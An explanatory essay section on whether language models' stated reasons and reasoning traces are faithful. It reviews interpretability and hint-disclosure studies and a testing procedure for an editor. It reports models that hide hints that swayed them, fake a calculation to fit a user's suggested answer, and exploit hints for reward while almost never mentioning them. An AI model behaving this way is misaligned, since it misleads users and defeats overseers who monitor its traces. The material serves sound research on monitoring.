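Researchers can also explain the model's choices from its internal activity, as they did with the planned rhymes described earlier. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, but it can miss things.

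### The right sum and the wrong method

Lindsey and colleagues compared the last two kinds of account by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The model answered 95. Its internal activity followed two routes at once. One estimated the total at about 92, while the other worked out the last digit, using the same feature for adding a 6 and a 9 that was active in the astronomical table. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

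When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. They suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them by a different process. The training text must also contain many writers' explanations of why they opened with an image of stillness, so the model could be imitating those when it explains the same choice.

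A reasoning trace can be wrong in the same way. Another problem required the model to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Its internal activity showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's supposed calculation changed to match. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and got the correct result whatever answer the user suggested.

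These are single examples, so they show that faithful and unfaithful reasoning can look alike on the page, but not how common either is.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

To measure how often a trace leaves out a real influence, researchers add one of their own. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put biasing material into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that it affected models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

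In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint and looked for cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length isn't evidence that a trace is complete.

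Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option after seeing it, then calculated

disclosure rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Two methods determined whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining traces to three other models.

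| Hint | Influenced answers | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours the option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags mark the option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
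| Someone took the option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's judgement, the overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

For the professor hint, the disclosure rate depended heavily on the definition of disclosure. Nearly all the traces counted when they only had to mention the professor, but only about half did when the reasoning had to depend on the professor's view. An editor reading a trace about the church clock has the same problem, because the line "residents need to plan" may appear in the trace without affecting the notice.

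Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the provider may have updated the model, so the results don't show that newer models disclose their reasons more often.

Some of the undisclosed hints may not have influenced the answer. Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint, so an unsure model could have switched to the hinted option by chance. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, because only 11% of answers switched to the option it suggested.

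A simpler keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and an answer like "C" leaves no room to mention the professor's hint. The gap is still a good reason to read the trace if the provider shows it.

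A favourite topic may be even harder for a model to disclose than a hint. The prompt mentions the professor, so the model can point to the words that influenced it. But if months of training have made a model likely to write about silence, nothing in the prompt describes that habit.

### Reports that depend on internal activity

Models can sometimes report on their internal activity when the text gives them no clue. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective:

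1. The report is accurate.
2. It would change if the internal state it describes changed.
3. The connection runs inside the model, so the model isn't just reading its own earlier output.
4. The model represents the state as its own state before describing it, and doesn't merely say a word that it has an impulse to say.

The arithmetic explanation fails the first condition. A model's correct statement that it is a language model fails the second if the model says so only because its developer trained it to.

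Lindsey needed a state whose content he knew, so he recorded a Claude model's activity just before it responded to a prompt like "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that roughly represents dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activity. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word for it and also identified the thought correctly.

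Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one. Injecting the patterns also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree.

One of the failures closely resembles a model bringing up a topic nobody requested. After Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern affected the text, but the model's report about itself was wrong.

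Lindsey also asked the model "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. An editor's question about a notice is closer to this one, because nobody has told the model what kind of influence to look for.

The earlier tests of prefilled answers showed that a model's judgment of whether it chose its own words can depend on its internal activity. Lindsey found this too, but he also found that the model can invent the reason for a choice. When he put the word "bread" into its reply and injected the matching pattern into its earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and then made up a reason for having thought of it. The editor who asks "Why silence?" is asking for a reason, so the model could invent the answer.

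### Holding one topic in mind while writing about another

Lindsey also tested whether models could represent one subject while writing about another. He prompted the model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's activity at each token of the sentence matched the pattern for that word.

In every model tested, the match was stronger when the instruction was to think about aquariums than when it was not to think about them. Even with the instruction not to, most models still showed a stronger match for aquariums than for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the match disappeared by the final layer, so the hidden topic had little chance to affect the sentence, but in older models the match remained.

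So a plain notice about dates could come from a model whose internal activity also represents stillness, and nobody could tell from the text. The experiment doesn't show that the model could report the hidden topic. Lindsey notes that controlling internal activity in this way may not require introspection, because the model may just carry forward a word that the prompt marked as important.

Some evidence suggests that models can report habits as well as momentary states. Lindsey describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model with a strong tendency to write about silence might likewise report it if asked about its habits in general. That could be a better question than why silence appears in a particular notice, and the editor can check the answer against a baseline.

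### Detecting a change and locating it

The injection experiments on Claude relied on another model to judge the replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* by giving the model a fixed set of answers. They listed ten words in a prompt and either added a concept pattern to the model's activity at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the position of the word where they had added the pattern, or answer "none". They considered only the first token of its answer, so the model had no earlier output to read for clues.

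| Model | Right position, concept added | Right position, random change added | Right answer of "none", nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 1% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 0% | 88% |

Choosing a position at random would score 10%. The first and last columns average six ways of labelling the positions, while the random changes used only one. The random changes were as large as the concept patterns, so the models were responding to something more specific than the size of the disturbance. The models also did poorly when the researchers typed the concept word into the list and left the internal activity alone.

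Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads in each model that produced the report. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers found 32 "gate" heads that affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that affected which position it named. When they combined the gate heads' activity from a run with a change at one position with the router heads' activity from a run with a change at another, the model named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

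Resetting the gate heads suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have information about its own activity and still answer "none". If the same is true of reasons, a model that doesn't mention that residents will miss the chimes may still have been influenced by it.

But that is a large step from these results. The researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best from a whole vocabulary, so the scores don't describe an average concept. They added the patterns in the first layer of the Llama and Gemma models and the fourth layer of the Qwen model, where activity is still close to the words of the prompt and far from any plan. And the models only had to report where a change was, which is much easier than explaining a paragraph.

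### Explanations that help someone predict the model

An explanation can be tested without looking inside the model, because a faithful one should help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. They scored the explanations with

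gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% adds 9 of the 30 points still available, a gain of 30%. The explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37% on this measure, and reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

They also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks. But a model's explanations may also fit its behaviour better simply because other models differ from it. Lindsey describes a study by Song and colleagues that found no further advantage when models predicted their own outputs.

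All five predictors made a wrong prediction after about 6% to 15% of explanations. In one case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle was a respectable reason, but it doesn't explain both choices.

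*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people, too, predicted a model's answers more accurately and confidently when given explanations. The improvement varied with how the researchers had altered the questions, so a favourable choice of test cases can make explanations look better than they are.

A model can also explain a verdict by showing what would change it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to make the smallest edit to a text that would reverse their own verdict on it. For example, a model that had judged a film review positive had to make it negative. The researchers then gave the edited text back to the model to judge again. The share of verdicts that reversed rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

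This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it sounds, because changing "wonderful" to "terrible" would reverse almost any reader's verdict on a review. But the method produces an explanation that anyone can check. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the reasons for their verdict before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, which made them look like better explanations, but they reversed the verdict less often.

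### A procedure for the church-clock brief

Suppose 12 of 20 replies to the church-clock brief include a passage about silence, and the model explains, "I wrote about silence because residents will miss the chimes." The editor can test this as follows:

1. Collect the replies before asking for any explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for one can itself make a model's answers worse.
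2. In several of the conversations, ask why the passage is there, without suggesting a reason. A model that tends to agree with its user may accept any reason it is offered.
3. Write down what the explanation predicts if the cited factor is removed, and what it predicts if something else changes.
4. Make a matched edit for each prediction and run both in new conversations. In the old one, the model could read its explanation and write to fit it.
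5. Give the replies to a scorer who doesn't know which brief produced them.

To remove the factor, the editor could add to the brief that "a loudspeaker will play a recording of the chimes at the usual times", so residents would have little to miss. A control edit could add that "a firm from the next town will carry out the repairs", which lengthens the brief by a similar amount but still leaves residents without the chimes. The table gives three invented sets of results, measured by how many replies out of 20 dwell on silence.

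| Original | Repair firm added | Recording added | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 2 | The explanation passes this test |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | The explanation is probably wrong |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | Any extra practical detail displaces the theme |

A model that writes about silence whenever a place goes quiet would also have dropped the theme in the first test, because a recording prevents the silence as well as the loss. The editor needs another edit that keeps the quiet but removes the residents' regret, such as a line saying that they voted for the break. If the model still dwells on silence in 11 of 20 replies, the residents' loss was not the reason for the theme.

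The second result may also have an exception. The residents' loss and the model's habit might each be enough to produce the theme of silence, so removing only one would change nothing. The loss would then be a real influence, even though the editor couldn't remove the silence by changing that part of the brief.

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of this kind don't suit models' explanations, and that a single run isn't enough because outputs vary. Repeating each brief 20 times deals with the variation, as long as the difference is large. The explanations vary too. If five conversations produce five different reasons for the same theme, they can't all be right, and the editor should test each one or discount them all.

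The editor can also use the prediction test. A colleague reads 20 altered briefs and guesses which will produce a passage about silence, and a second colleague does the same after reading the model's explanation. If the first gets 12 right and the second gets 16, the gain is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 50%. With only 20 briefs, the gain could easily be luck, and the colleagues might differ in skill, so it is better to use several people in each group.

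For an open-weight model, an investigator can compare the explanation with internal evidence. They could patch in activations from a brief in which residents won't miss the service, using the controls described earlier. If the passages about silence disappear, evidence from both inside and outside the model supports the explanation.

An explanation that passes all these tests is a reliable guide to the model's behaviour with similar briefs. The model may still have guessed the reason correctly, as a good editor could, rather than found it by examining itself.

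### How much to rely on a reasoning trace

A trace has an advantage over a later explanation because the model writes it before the answer and can use it. Researchers can test whether the model uses the trace by changing it. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal with the task. If a provider lets users edit the trace, the editor could replace "open with the quiet" with "open with the dates" and see whether the notice then opens with the dates.

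Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a trace can help monitor a model even if it doesn't exactly match the internal computation. For an editor, it may be enough that the trace reveals a misreading, as it did with the infertile rabbits in the altered puzzle. A trace that identifies the notice's reader as "the repair firm's customers" would be just as useful.

The case against relying on traces is mainly that they omit real influences. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that one phrase in the brief caused the meditation, and the trace doesn't mention the phrase. Assume that 5% of traces would mention it even if it had no effect. If traces mention 70% of real influences, roughly the average in Young's experiment, the chance that the phrase was the cause falls to 24%. If they mention 25%, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, the chance falls only to 44%, so the editor has learned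 very little.

The omissions may not be random either. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In its trace, a model might therefore question an impossible date but never mention the ordinary phrase that turned a notice into an essay.

Training can make this worse. Chen and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Such training rewards the answer, so a model can learn to use a shortcut without learning to write about it. Raters who prefer reflective prose could also teach a model to write about silence and fill its traces with sensible remarks about residents and dates. If a trace mentions people's plans but removing the planning clause makes no difference to 20 replies, the editor should trust the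 replies over the trace.
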